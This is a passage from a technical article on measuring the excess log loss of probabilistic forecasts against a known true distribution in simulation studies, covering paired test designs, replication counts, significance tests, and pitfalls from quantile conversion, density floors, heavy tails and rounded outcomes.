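A forecaster who issued the same normal distribution every day, with the variance matched to the long-run average, would have an expected excess over the simulator reference of one quarter of the variance of hₜ, or 0.0132 nats. The observable reference cannot do worse than that, so the missing information is at most 0.0132 nats. Volatility varies fairly little in this process. If the shocks to hₜ were three times as large, the bound would be nine times as large, at 0.118 nats, and a researcher who used the simulator reference could easily mistake the missing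 information for a defect in the forecasting method.

The observable reference has no simple formula here, because it averages over every path the hidden volatility could have taken. Researchers approximate it with a particle filter, which the 2026 paper uses to compute the likelihood of its simulated returns.

1. Keep a large number K of simulated values, called particles, for yesterday's hidden state.
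2. Move each one forward a day using the equation for hₜ, with a fresh random shock.
3. Calculate the density that each particle's volatility gives to today's actual return.
4. Average the K densities. The log of this average is the day's log-likelihood.
5. Give more weight to the particles under which today's return was more likely, and repeat the next day.

Running this at the true parameters gives the score of the observable reference. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of a noisy average is biased downward, so with too few particles the reference looks worse than it is and every method's excess looks too small.

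*Semiparametric stochastic volatility modelling using penalized splines* (2013) fits three models to the first 3,000 observations of each simulated series and compares their log-likelihoods on the final 1,000 with that of the model that generated the data. A log-likelihood of the returns alone averages over the hidden volatility, so the difference in scores combines estimation error with the methods' own error and excludes the effect of not observing the volatility.

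A researcher can also deliberately vary the method's own error. *Forecasting observables with particle filters* (2019) fits a stochastic volatility model to data from that same model, and then to data from a process with sudden jumps in the price, the volatility or both. In each case it scores the forecasts over 250 further time steps. The model cannot represent the jumps, so the second experiment would leave some excess even with unlimited training data.

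### The posterior-risk framework of August 2026

A benchmark needs an exact or nearly exact Bayesian reference to separate estimation error from a method's own error, but this reference is hard to compute for flexible models. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) build one for 13 regression datasets in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They use it to test methods that report both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the process that generates the outcome.

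One approach treats the true process as an unknown function f with a known prior. Conditioning that prior on the training sample gives the distribution of functions that remain plausible, called the reference posterior. The posterior risk of a forecast at an input x is its expected loss when f is drawn from the reference posterior and the outcome is drawn from f. The aleatoric part of this risk is the loss that would remain if the forecaster knew f, averaged over the reference posterior. The epistemic part is the rest. It divides into the loss due to the spread of the plausible functions and a "deployment gap", the extra loss of the forecast compared with the best one available from the sample.

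Under the log score these become an average entropy, a mutual information and a KL divergence. The last two match the estimation error and the method's own error above, except that Wizgall and colleagues condition on the training set the method received, while the earlier split averages over training sets. They treat hidden variables as noise, with no separate term. With normal noise of variance σ² and a normal posterior of variance τ² for the mean, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + τ²/σ²). Setting σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/n gives ½ ln(1 + 1/n), the flat-prior result for the unknown mean. Their decomposition also holds for every other proper score, with that score's own entropy and divergence.

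The distance to the true function that generated the data is the right measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. Wizgall and colleagues object that a forecast can land near the true function by luck in a region with almost no data. Its excess there would be close to zero, although the forecaster had every reason to be unsure. This luck averages out over replications. They also reject the spread of the method's own posterior as a target, since a model that is too simple can be very confident and badly wrong. Both objections are sound if the question is instead what a forecaster ought to believe.

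They kept the real inputs of each dataset and replaced the outcomes with simulated ones. To do this, they drew a function from a prior and added normal noise with a known variance. They then computed the posterior from the same prior and the resulting sample. The priors were Gaussian processes (which produce random functions whose values are jointly normal), sums of regression trees, and small neural networks. Combining these with four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage gave 312 tasks, and they ran each with 10 random seeds. Training sets had between 336 and 4,771 points. The posterior has an exact formula for Gaussian processes, and for the other two families they drew 1,000 functions from it by Monte Carlo. As a check, they confirmed that the posterior's central 90% intervals contained the true function about 90% of the time.

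They then compared 17 methods by the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty estimates and the ground truth across inputs. The average correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods that build on Gaussian processes did best on both. Every method's epistemic estimates correlated more strongly with the spread of the reference posterior than with the full epistemic risk, which suggests that the estimates largely do not capture the methods' own bias.

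These experiments use squared error, not the log score, so the results are not in nats. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so a method that reported ten times too much uncertainty everywhere could still score 1. Other researchers could use the stored posterior draws to compute the log-score version without generating new data.

Some methods predict the parameters of a joint distribution over the mean and variance. Wizgall and colleagues point out that many settings of those parameters produce exactly the same predictive distribution but divide the uncertainty differently between noise and posterior spread. These settings have the same NLL on every possible outcome, so held-out NLL cannot show which division is right, however much test data there is. In the benchmark, one such method's estimates of noise and posterior spread ranked inputs almost identically, with a correlation of 1.00, while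 the correlation between the true noise and the true posterior spread was 0.42.

The choice of prior affected the results somewhat. Tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 out of 17 when the true functions came from the tree prior, and 12.8 under the other priors. The best three and worst two methods were the same under all three families of priors. The relevance of a Bayesian reference depends on its prior, so a researcher who uses one should at least try a second prior that favours a different kind of method.

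## Estimating the gap and its uncertainty

The expected excess NLL is an average over every outcome and every training set the simulator could produce. A study draws only some of each, so the gap it measures is an estimate. The likely size of its error depends mostly on how the researcher allocates the simulated data.

### The procedure as two loops

A simulation study has two nested loops. The inner loop estimates the gap by averaging the log ratio ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) over N test pairs, where p is the reference density and q is the fitted forecast. The outer loop repeats this for J replications and averages the J gaps. The parameters of the data-generating process can stay fixed or change with each replication. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of neural-network classifiers, used 10 replications with 1,000 test samples in each. It drew a new classification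 problem each time, so its average describes a family of problems. Keeping the parameters fixed gives a more precise estimate, but only for one process.

Osband and colleagues also chose each method's settings with a grid search that minimised the KL score itself. A researcher who tunes this way should compute the final scores on new problems, because the chosen settings will be partly fitted to the problems used in the search.

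### Why both densities need the same outcomes

For forecast A in the running example, let e = y − x be the noise in an outcome. The log ratio is

ln p − ln q = ½(e − 0.2)² − ½e² = 0.02 − 0.2e.

Since e follows N(0, 1), the log ratio has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of an average over n independent test points is its typical distance from the expected value, here 0.2/√n. With 400 points it is 0.01, so the expected gap of 0.02 is two standard errors from zero.

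If the researcher scores the truth on one test set and A on another, the e² terms no longer cancel. The truth's NLL has a variance of 0.50 and A's has a variance of 0.54, compared with 0.04 for the log ratio, so each test set needs about 10,400 points to reach the same precision. On shared outcomes the two scores have a correlation of 0.96, because an unusual outcome raises the NLL of both forecasts.

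A subtler mistake is to subtract the truth's exact entropy, 1.419, from A's average NLL instead of subtracting the truth's average NLL on the same test points. A few unusual outcomes can raise both averages, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of this shared noise. Subtracting the exact entropy leaves the noise in, so it takes about 5,400 test points to estimate the gap as precisely as 400 paired points do.

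The table gives the number of test points that puts each expected difference two standard errors from zero.

| Comparison | Mean difference | SD of difference | Paired points | Points in each of two separate test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and the truth | 0.020 | 0.200 | 400 | 10,400 |
| B and the truth | 0.030 | 0.216 | 214 | 3,400 |
| C and the truth | 0.058 | 0.398 | 187 | 2,040 |
| A and B | 0.010 | 0.294 | 3,800 | 34,300 |

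Ranking A against B takes almost ten times as many points as showing that A is imperfect. The two forecasts are wrong in different ways, so the difference between their scores is small on average but varies a lot from point to point.

When a forecast is close to the truth, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL divergence. It therefore takes about 8/δ paired test points for a gap of δ nats to be two standard errors from zero, which is 400 for a gap of 0.02 and 8,000 for a gap of 0.001. With separate test sets and normal outcomes, it takes about 4/δ² points, or 4 million for a gap of 0.001.

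These sample sizes are minimums. With 400 points, the measured gap for A is as likely to fall below two standard errors as above. The researcher needs about 785 points for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

### The check for non-overlapping intervals

Deshpande and colleagues use a common method of deciding whether one model has a better expected score. They calculate each model's average score plus or minus two standard errors, and declare a winner only if the two intervals do not overlap.

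Checking whether the two intervals overlap is too strict. It doesn't use the pairing of scores on the same test points, and it adds the two standard errors, although the standard error of a difference between independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 2,000 test points, the truth's interval is 1.419 ± 0.032 and A's is 1.439 ± 0.033, so they overlap. They would separate only at about 20,800 points. The paired gap on the same 2,000 points is 0.020 ± 0.009, more than four standard errors from zero.

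Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that two models' scores on one test set are generally correlated, and say they don't expect a more careful treatment to change their conclusions. They are right about the differences they report. The standard deviation of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, so if two-standard-error intervals do not overlap, the scores differ by more than two standard errors of the difference. Overlapping intervals, however, are not evidence that two forecasts are equally good. In a simulation, reading them that way could make a flawed forecast seem to match the truth. The fix is to subtract the two models' scores at each test point before calculating the standard error, which takes one line of code.

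### When a wrong forecast beats the truth

With 100 test points, the standard error of A's measured gap is 0.02, as large as the true gap. The measured gap is then negative about 16% of the time, which makes A appear to score better than the true distribution. With 400 points, this happens about 2% of the time.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) reaches the same figures for yes-or-no questions scored with the squared error. Each question has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster is always ten percentage points off. On average, that forecaster scores 0.01 worse per question than one who knows the true probability, and the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1 to 10, as it is for forecast A. By MacKay's normal approximation, the worse forecaster wins 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The log score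 gives nearly the same ratio here, with a mean gap of 0.0204 nats and a standard deviation of 0.203.

MacKay also shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores over N questions is at most about δ/√N. The unpredictability of the events hardly matters, because both forecasters face the same ones. MacKay won a forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002. He judged that a margin of about 0.02 would be needed to show skill and concluded that his win was probably luck.

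Researchers should report negative gaps as they are. Replacing them with zero before averaging over replications inflates the average gap for every method, and does so most for the best methods.

Even a small negative average gap can suggest a bug. If a forecast q is fixed before the test outcomes are drawn from the true distribution p, the expected likelihood ratio q/p over the whole test set is at most one. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the forecast's total log-likelihood beats the truth's by t nats or more is therefore at most exp(−t). This bound holds for any test-set size and any distribution, with no normal approximation. An advantage of 5 nats or more has a probability below 1%, and on 1,000 test points 5 nats is an average gap of only −0.005. A researcher who sees such an advantage should check whether test data leaked into the fitting, whether the reference matches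 the simulator, and whether both densities are in the same units.

### Variation between training sets

A large test set gives a precise estimate of how good one fitted forecast is, but no information about how the same method would have done with another training set.

Suppose a method's true gap varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the log ratio for any one fit varies between test points with a standard deviation of 0.3. With J training sets and N test points for each, the standard error of the overall average is

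√(0.02²/J + 0.3²/(J × N)).

Every design below uses 100,000 test points in total.

| Training sets | Test points for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0011 |

Pooling the 100,000 log ratios and treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.0009 in every row, which is seven times too small for the design with 10 training sets. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the J gaps, one per replication, divided by √J. It includes both kinds of variation without separating them. With only 10 replications, a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, because ten values give a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

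Fitting usually takes most of the computing time. If one fit takes as long as c test evaluations, the most efficient number of test points per fit is (0.3/0.02) × √c. For c = 10,000 that is 1,500, and any remaining computing time is better used for more training sets.

Simple models can need more replications than complicated ones. The plug-in forecast N(ȳ, 1) for an unknown mean, fitted to ten observations, has an expected excess of 0.05 nats, but its excess varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 0.071. Estimating the expected excess to within 10% therefore takes about 200 training sets, even if each divergence is exact. A well-specified model with 40 parameters needs only about five, because the errors in its many parameters partly average out.

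Pairing helps here too. With ten observations, the flat-prior forecast, N(ȳ, 1 + 1/n), has an expected excess only 0.0023 nats below that of the plug-in forecast. About 30 training sets are enough to put this difference two standard errors from zero if both methods use the same sets, compared with about 6,600 per method if they use separate ones.

Fitting can also add randomness, for instance through a neural network's starting weights. *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors* (2026) compares wind forecasts on real data with only one training record, and repeats the training ten times with different random numbers. The standard deviations across those runs measure the randomness of fitting but not the effect of a different training record. In a simulation, using a new random seed in each replication captures both sources of variation.

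Drawing new parameters adds another level of variation. When a study draws ten target distributions and five training samples from each, as Zhang and Deng do, its 50 runs include only ten independent draws from the family of targets. To draw a conclusion about the family, the researcher should average the runs within each target and calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

### Integrating over the outcome

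Deshpande and colleagues define a model's expected score as an integral over the true distribution and treat the test-set average as an estimate of it, because with real data nobody can evaluate the integral. In a simulation the researcher often can. At each test input x, the log ratio at one sampled outcome gives way to its average over all outcomes,

KL(x) = ∫ p(y | x) ln [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] dy.

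Integrating over y removes the noise from sampling it and leaves only the variation across inputs and training sets. For forecast A the integral is 0.02 at every x, so one input gives the exact answer. When the outcome is a category, the integral is a short sum, so there is little reason to sample y.

Integrating over continuous outcomes on a grid at each test input is worthwhile when outcome noise accounts for much of the standard error. In the design with 100 training sets and 1,000 test points each, removing that noise would lower the standard error from 0.0022 to 0.0020. With 50 test points each, the standard error would fall from 0.0047 to about 0.0020, provided the divergence is similar at most inputs. The method suits outcomes with one or two dimensions, and models such as mixture density networks, which run once per input and can then evaluate the density at any number of outcomes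 with little extra computation. In higher dimensions a grid needs far too many points, and sampling several outcomes per input is a reasonable compromise.

The grid must reach far into the tails, because most of the penalty for a narrow forecast comes from outcomes there. For forecast C, whose standard deviation is 20% too small, the true divergence is 0.058. Integrating only over outcomes within three true standard deviations of the centre gives 0.050, and stopping at two gives −0.005, which is impossible because a divergence cannot be negative. Heavy tails can also make the standard errors given above for sampling unreliable, since they assume that the log ratio has a finite variance.

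### Tests of equal accuracy

Forecasters working with real data usually summarise a comparison with a significance test, and the standard one comes from Diebold and Mariano (1991), *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*. Its null hypothesis is that two forecasts have the same expected loss. The test allows almost any loss function and errors that are correlated over time and between the two forecasts. The statistic is the average difference in loss divided by its standard error, and it approximately follows N(0, 1) under the null hypothesis. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, describes it as a test of whether the mean of an observed series, the loss differences, is zero. The test assumes only that this series has a constant mean, a finite variance and autocovariances that depend only on the time between observations.

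The only complication is the standard error. If today's difference in loss resembles yesterday's, n days contain less information than n independent observations. The variance of the average is then approximately

(1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_L)],

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is their covariance at a lag of j days. If the correlation is 0.6 at one day and falls by the same factor each day after that, the standard error doubles.

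L can be chosen from the forecast horizon, because the same unpredictable events affect forecasts for overlapping periods. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) cites Diebold and Mariano's observation that the errors of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead are independent once they are k or more steps apart, so L = k − 1 is a natural choice. In *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors*, forecasts issued within 14 days of each other overlap, and L is 14. The paper's test first averages the score differences over all sites and lead times for each starting time, which avoids treating thousands of related forecasts as separate evidence.

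Amisano and Giacomini apply the same idea to the log score and allow some outcomes to be given more weight. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, point out that without weights the null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal KL divergences from the truth. This is the hypothesis of interest when comparing two methods in a simulation study.

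The weighted version has a serious flaw, which Diks and colleagues demonstrate with an example where the true distribution is known. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a risk manager counts only the scores of outcomes below −2.6. A Student-t forecast with the same variance and five degrees of freedom has a higher density than the truth at every one of those outcomes. At −3, for example, its density is 0.0077 against 0.0044. The t forecast therefore scores higher whenever such an outcome occurs, and a larger sample only strengthens the evidence for the wrong forecast. Diks and colleagues fix this by also scoring the total probability that a forecast gives to the region outside the tail.

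With independent test pairs, the Diebold-Mariano test reduces to the paired comparison above. With a simulated time series, simulating many independent series and using one average from each avoids the need to choose L. Within a single series, if the reference is the true one-step distribution given the past, each log ratio equals that step's KL divergence plus an error whose mean given the past is zero. The log ratios are therefore correlated only to the extent that the forecast's quality changes predictably over time.

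In a simulation, there is little value in testing whether a learned forecast differs significantly from the true distribution. Every learned forecast is at least slightly wrong, and the researcher can make the test set large enough to detect the error. With a million points, a gap of 0.000008 nats will be two standard errors from zero. The size of the gap and its standard error are more informative than whether the gap is significant.

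### Forecasts, methods and models

Diebold insists that the test compares forecasts, not the models that produced them, and complains that much of the later literature missed this. "Method 1 beats method 2" can mean three different things.

One claim is that the first of two fitted forecasts, taken as given, is better than the second. A single training set and a large test set can settle this. A stronger claim is that method 1 produces better forecasts than method 2 on average across training sets of this size. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that forecasters choosing between methods need to assess this second claim. They define a method to include the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of data for estimation. A third claim is that model 1 would forecast better than model 2 if each model's parameters were set to the values their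 estimates approach with unlimited data.

Two methods that tie with unlimited training data can differ when trained on a finite sample. Suppose the truth is a linear regression, and the second method differs from the first only by adding 40 irrelevant inputs. With unlimited data, the extra coefficients go to zero and the two forecasts are identical. With 1,000 training pairs, the second method's expected excess log loss is about 0.02 nats higher, because it has 40 more coefficients to estimate.

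Claims about methods are hard to test with only one real history. Giacomini and White re-estimate each method on a moving window of recent data and test the null hypothesis that nothing known today predicts which forecast will do better tomorrow. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that this hypothesis cannot be true when forecasters use such a window. They also find that the approach can reject far too often or too rarely when the question is about average accuracy. A simulation study can avoid this dispute because independent replications give independent gaps, so an ordinary paired test on those gaps tests the claim about methods directly.

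### Many comparisons at once

A simulation study often compares many methods on several processes. If there are no real differences in 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, replace separate intervals with simultaneous bands, which contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability. In one of their examples, a model of the US economy with parameters that change over time improves on a version with constant parameters by 15% at the shortest horizon. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubles the width of the band around the improvements. The simultaneous band is wider still, and the improvement is significant only for the first three quarters.

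The simplest simultaneous band, the Bonferroni band, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons at the 5% level, each interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Picking the best of 20 methods also favours the ones that were lucky. In a simulation, the researcher can correct for this by drawing new training and test sets after picking the winner and reporting only the gap measured on those, which is rarely possible with real data.

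## Samples, quantiles, zero densities and heavy tails

So far every forecast has had a density that the researcher could evaluate at the outcome. Many methods return something else, such as a thousand simulated outcomes or a list of quantiles, which the researcher must convert to a density before computing an NLL. This conversion can change the score by more than the differences the study is meant to measure.

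### Forecasts that come as samples

A Bayesian method usually produces many parameter values drawn from the posterior, and one simulated outcome for each. There are two main ways to get a density from them.

Kernel smoothing uses only the simulated outcomes and puts a small bump of probability on each. If the model has a formula for the density of the outcome given its parameters, the researcher can instead evaluate that formula at the actual outcome for every parameter draw and average the results.

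Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared the two methods in a simulation where they knew the exact forecast, a Student-t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. They used dependent draws, like real posterior draws, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Under the log score, averaging the formula over 50 parameter draws was better than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the continuous ranked probability score, averaging needed about 150 draws to be better. The log score of kernel smoothing also varied a lot from run to run, even with large samples.

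Smoothing does badly because of the tails. With 1,000 draws that have a standard deviation of 1, a common rule sets the width of each bump at 0.27. An outcome one unit beyond the largest draw then has an NLL of about 13.6 nats, which rises to about 35 at two units. These penalties depend on the bump's shape and where the largest draw happened to fall, and hardly at all on the model.

Averaging over parameter draws requires a closed-form conditional density, which is unavailable when the forecast is for a complicated transformation of the model's simulated output. Some researchers instead fit a normal distribution to the simulated outcomes. Unless the forecast distribution is normal, this introduces an error that more draws cannot eliminate. The resulting log score depends on the draws only through their mean and variance, so two forecasts that share both get the same score even if their shapes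 differ.

Krüger and colleagues' proof that the averaged density converges to the exact forecast under the log score requires the outcomes to lie in a bounded interval, though they believe the result holds more widely. For the continuous ranked probability score, they needed only a finite mean. That score can also be computed directly from the simulated outcomes, without a density, so it is the natural choice when a method produces only samples.

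### Averaging inside the logarithm

Suppose a researcher averages the densities that m independent draws give to the outcome. Let q be the exact density and r the standard deviation of a single draw's density divided by q. The average is then q(1 + ε), where ε has mean zero and variance r²/m. For small ε, −ln(1 + ε) is approximately −ε + ε²/2, and taking expectations gives

expected NLL of the average ≈ −ln q + r²/(2m).

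The average density is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. With r = 1 and m = 10 draws, the penalty is 0.05 nats, two and a half times forecast A's excess of 0.02. Reducing it to 0.001 takes 500 draws.

The relative deviation r is larger for unusual outcomes. In the earlier example with a hidden variable z of variance 0.36 and noise of variance 0.64, the exact forecast without z is N(μ, 1). If a researcher approximates it by drawing ten values of z and averaging the densities N(μ + z, 0.64), the formula gives a penalty of 0.004 nats for an outcome at μ and about 0.10 nats for one two units away. The average penalty over all outcomes is about 0.028 nats, even though the exact forecast has zero excess.

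If the method's forecast is the average of ten draws, the 0.028 nats belong in its score. They are an error only when the ten draws approximate a forecast that the method could have computed more exactly.

One correction relies on the bias shrinking in proportion to 1/m. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates how much information one time series carries about another, derives the same formula and tests it on a model of 50 neurons. It computes the estimate for several values of m, fits a line to the results against 1/m, and extends the line to 1/m = 0. The points fell on a straight line, which also suggests that m was large enough for the formula to apply.

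Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, used the jackknife, a standard method for removing this kind of bias. The simplest version, written out in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018), takes m times the log of the full average and subtracts m − 1 times the mean of the logs obtained by leaving out one draw at a time. A bias of c/m contributes c to each term, so it cancels. The corrected estimate is noisier, and it can err in the forecast's favour as well as against it.

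Neither correction helps if the draws miss the parameter values that matter. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) shows that an estimate of this kind exceeds the true log density by b nats or more with probability at most exp(−b), but no such bound limits how far it can fall below. *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation* (Agrawal and Domke, 2025) reports estimates that were wrong by hundreds of nats even with a million samples. It also proves that the problem can get worse quickly as the test data differ more from the training data, the number of hidden dimensions grows, or the test set grows relative to the training set. An implausibly bad score for a Bayesian method is therefore a reason to check the estimate before blaming the method.

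### Forecasts that come as quantiles

Some models return only quantiles (the time-series model TimesFM-3 returns nine). Quantiles determine how much probability lies between neighbouring values but not how it is spread. The simplest rule is to spread the probability evenly within each interval. If the 80% quantile is 0.842 and the 90% quantile is 1.282, the interval between them contains 10% of the probability and is 0.44 wide, so the density there is 0.1/0.44 = 0.227.

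Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and a model returns its nine deciles (the 10%, 20%, …, 90% quantiles) exactly. Spreading the probability evenly between adjacent deciles lowers the expected log-likelihood by only 0.002 nats over the central 80% of outcomes. The other 20% fall beyond the outermost deciles, where the model gives only the total probability on each side, 0.1. A common choice there is an exponential tail, whose density at a distance d beyond the last decile is (0.1/b) exp(−d/b), with b chosen by the researcher.

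| Density beyond the outer quantiles | Total excess NLL |
|---|---|
| None | infinite |
| Exponential, b = 0.22 | 0.082 |
| Exponential, b = 0.44 | 0.005 |
| Exponential, b = 0.88 | 0.036 |

The middle value makes the tail start at the density of the neighbouring interval, and it works well here because normal tails are light. The other two values also match all nine quantiles exactly, but both give a larger excess than forecast A. If the true distribution had heavier tails, the best b would be larger.

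A researcher who needs an NLL from quantiles should therefore choose the tail rule on validation data, apply it to every method that returns quantiles, and report how much the ranking changes under another reasonable rule. The interpolation also fails if two quantiles are equal, because the density between them is infinite, or if they are out of order, which happens with some models.

### Zero densities and floors

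A forecast that gives zero density to 1% of outcomes has an infinite expected NLL, however good it is for the other 99%. A test set of 1,000 points will contain about ten such outcomes, so its average NLL will also be infinite.

Some zero densities are only rounding errors. Standard double precision rounds a normal density to zero beyond about 39 standard deviations from the centre, and taking the logarithm then gives minus infinity. Computing the log density directly from its formula avoids this.

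For the remaining zeros, many researchers set a floor, so that any density below, say, 10⁻⁶ counts as 10⁻⁶. Each such outcome then has an NLL of 13.8 nats, and if 1% of outcomes are affected, they add 0.138 nats to the average. With a floor of 10⁻¹² they add 0.276. Suppose forecast D has zero density for 1% of outcomes and the other 99% contribute 1.40 nats to its average, while forecast E has no zeros and an average of 1.60. D then averages 1.538 with the first floor and 1.676 with the second, so it beats E only with the first.

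| Floor | Average NLL of D | Average NLL of E | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.538 | 1.600 | D |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.676 | 1.600 | E |
| None | infinite | 1.600 | E |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The floor also depends on the unit of measurement, because a density of 10⁻⁶ per metre is 10⁻³ per kilometre. A floored density no longer integrates to one, so the proof that the truth has the best expected score fails. A forecaster who knew about the floor could move all probability from the tails to the centre and still be scored at the floor density whenever a tail outcome occurred.

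Riu (2022), in *MCD*, used a density floor when comparing a new method of conditional density estimation with ten others on nine density models. Each method trained on 100 observations. At each of 100 test inputs, Riu evaluated the true and estimated densities at 10,000 evenly spaced outcomes, raised any value of either density below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, and summed the true density times the log ratio. The published formula omits the grid spacing, so its values rank methods on one process but are not in nats per outcome.

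The floor limits the penalties. Where the true density is 0.01 and the forecast's is zero, the log ratio is 9.2 with this floor and would be 23 with a floor of 10⁻¹². Riu's method had the lowest divergence on six of the nine models and tied for the lowest on a seventh. Some other methods had very large scores, up to 22, and a different floor might have changed them a lot.

The method multiplies a kernel estimate of the outcome's overall distribution by a ratio that a classifier learns. On a model with jumps, five neural networks and a linear classifier all scored 1.352 or 1.353, which suggests that the conversion mattered more than the learning on some models. The shared kernel estimate is a likely reason for the similar scores, though all six classifiers also used the same floor and grid.

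A better remedy than a floor is to mix every forecast with a broad density g that covers all possible outcomes:

new forecast = (1 − ε) × old forecast + ε × g.

Mixing the old forecast with a density g, where g has weight ε, gives another density, so the log score remains proper. The mixture raises the NLL of any outcome by at most −ln(1 − ε), about 0.01 nats when ε is 0.01. Where the old forecast has zero density, the NLL is −ln(ε g(y)), which is large but finite. For example, it is 7.8 nats when ε is 0.01 and g(y) is 0.04. In a simulation, the overall distribution of outcomes, ignoring x, is a convenient g. The researcher should choose ε on validation data.

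### Heavy tails

A forecast with a positive density everywhere can still cause problems. Suppose the truth is a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3 and produces extreme outcomes far more often than a normal distribution. The best normal forecast is N(0, 3), with an expected excess of 0.195 nats.

The excess is finite because the NLL of a normal forecast grows with y², and the average of y² is finite. But the variance of the log ratio depends on the average of y⁴, so it is infinite for this distribution. The sample standard deviation therefore keeps growing as the test set grows, and the usual interval of two standard errors is not justified. The error of the average shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as many test points instead of four. Deshpande and colleagues assume a finite variance when they derive their confidence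 interval and call the assumption mild, which it usually is.

Nearly half of the expected gap of 0.195 nats comes from the 0.2% of outcomes that are more than 10 from the centre. In a test set of 10,000 points, the most extreme outcome is typically about 28 from the centre and adds about 0.012 nats to the average. In about one test set in 100, it is beyond 130 and adds 0.28 nats or more, which is more than the whole expected gap. Most test sets therefore give an average somewhat too low, and a few give one far too high.

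If the true distribution is Cauchy, the mean of y² is infinite, and so is the expected excess log loss of every normal forecast. The true distribution has finite entropy, so the infinite loss comes from the forecast. A researcher can't see this directly in a test set, because every finite sample has a finite average loss. The average keeps rising, in large jumps, as the researcher adds data.

Integrating over the outcome works for the Student-t truth, but a grid that stops at ±10 would miss nearly half the gap. Krüger and colleagues also had to cut off their integrals where the log densities were no longer finite. A researcher can report how much of the average comes from the five largest log ratios, which takes no extra simulation. Comparing two normal forecasts with the same variance is safe even with this heavy-tailed truth, because the y² terms cancel and the difference in NLL has a finite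 variance.

A forecast with a tiny gap, on the other hand, can still have the wrong tails. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions on the score, some distribution with a different kind of tail always comes arbitrarily close to the truth in expected score. The mixture above is an example. If the truth is N(0, 1), a forecast that is 99.9% N(0, 1) and 0.1% Cauchy has an excess of at most 0.001 nats. Yet it gives an outcome beyond 10 a probability of about 6 in 100,000, when the true probability is less than 1 in 10²². Anyone who trusted the forecast because of its small excess would badly misprice insurance against such outcomes.

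### Rounded and repeated outcomes

Outcomes that repeat exactly cause the opposite problem. Deshpande and colleagues credit Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and Kohonen and Suomela, with showing in 2005 that a continuous forecast of discrete data can reach an arbitrarily high log-likelihood by concentrating its probability in ever smaller intervals.

Suppose a simulator draws outcomes from N(0, 1) and records them to one decimal place. A forecast could place a spike of width 0.001 at every multiple of 0.1, each with the correct probability. Inside the spikes its density is 100 times that of N(0, 1), so its average NLL is 4.6 nats lower than that of N(0, 1). Making the spikes ten times narrower lowers it by another 2.3 nats. The same problem arises when only some outcomes repeat. If 1% of outcomes are exactly zero, as with daily rainfall or clipped values, a forecast that puts 1% of its probability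 in a spike of width 10⁻¹² at zero has an NLL of −23 for each of them, which lowers its average by 0.23 nats.

A flexible model can learn such spikes in training, since they also improve its training score. Leaving out each point when scoring it normally stops kernel widths from shrinking to zero, but this fails if every value in the sample occurs at least twice, because each point then has a duplicate whose kernel is centred on the same value.

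In a simulation, the easiest remedy is not to round. When rounding is part of the process under study, the researcher should score the probability of the rounding interval. For a recorded value of 1.3, that is the probability of a value between 1.25 and 1.35, which is 0.0171 under N(0, 1) and 0.0218 under forecast A at x = 0. The log ratio is −0.24, which matches the log ratio of the densities at 1.3 to two decimals. A forecast cannot raise its score without limit by placing spikes at the rounded values, because no interval can have a probability above one. For rainfall, the forecast should state a probability of exactly zero rain and a density for positive amounts, and the reference should take the same form.

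Some forecasts provide only a density that is hard to integrate over an interval. For these, adding uniform noise as wide as the rounding interval to every training and test outcome removes the repeated values. By Jensen's inequality, the expected log density of the noisy outcome, plus the log of the interval's width, is at most the log probability of the interval, so the adjusted score can understate a forecast's performance but not overstate it.

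### Whether infinite penalties are deserved

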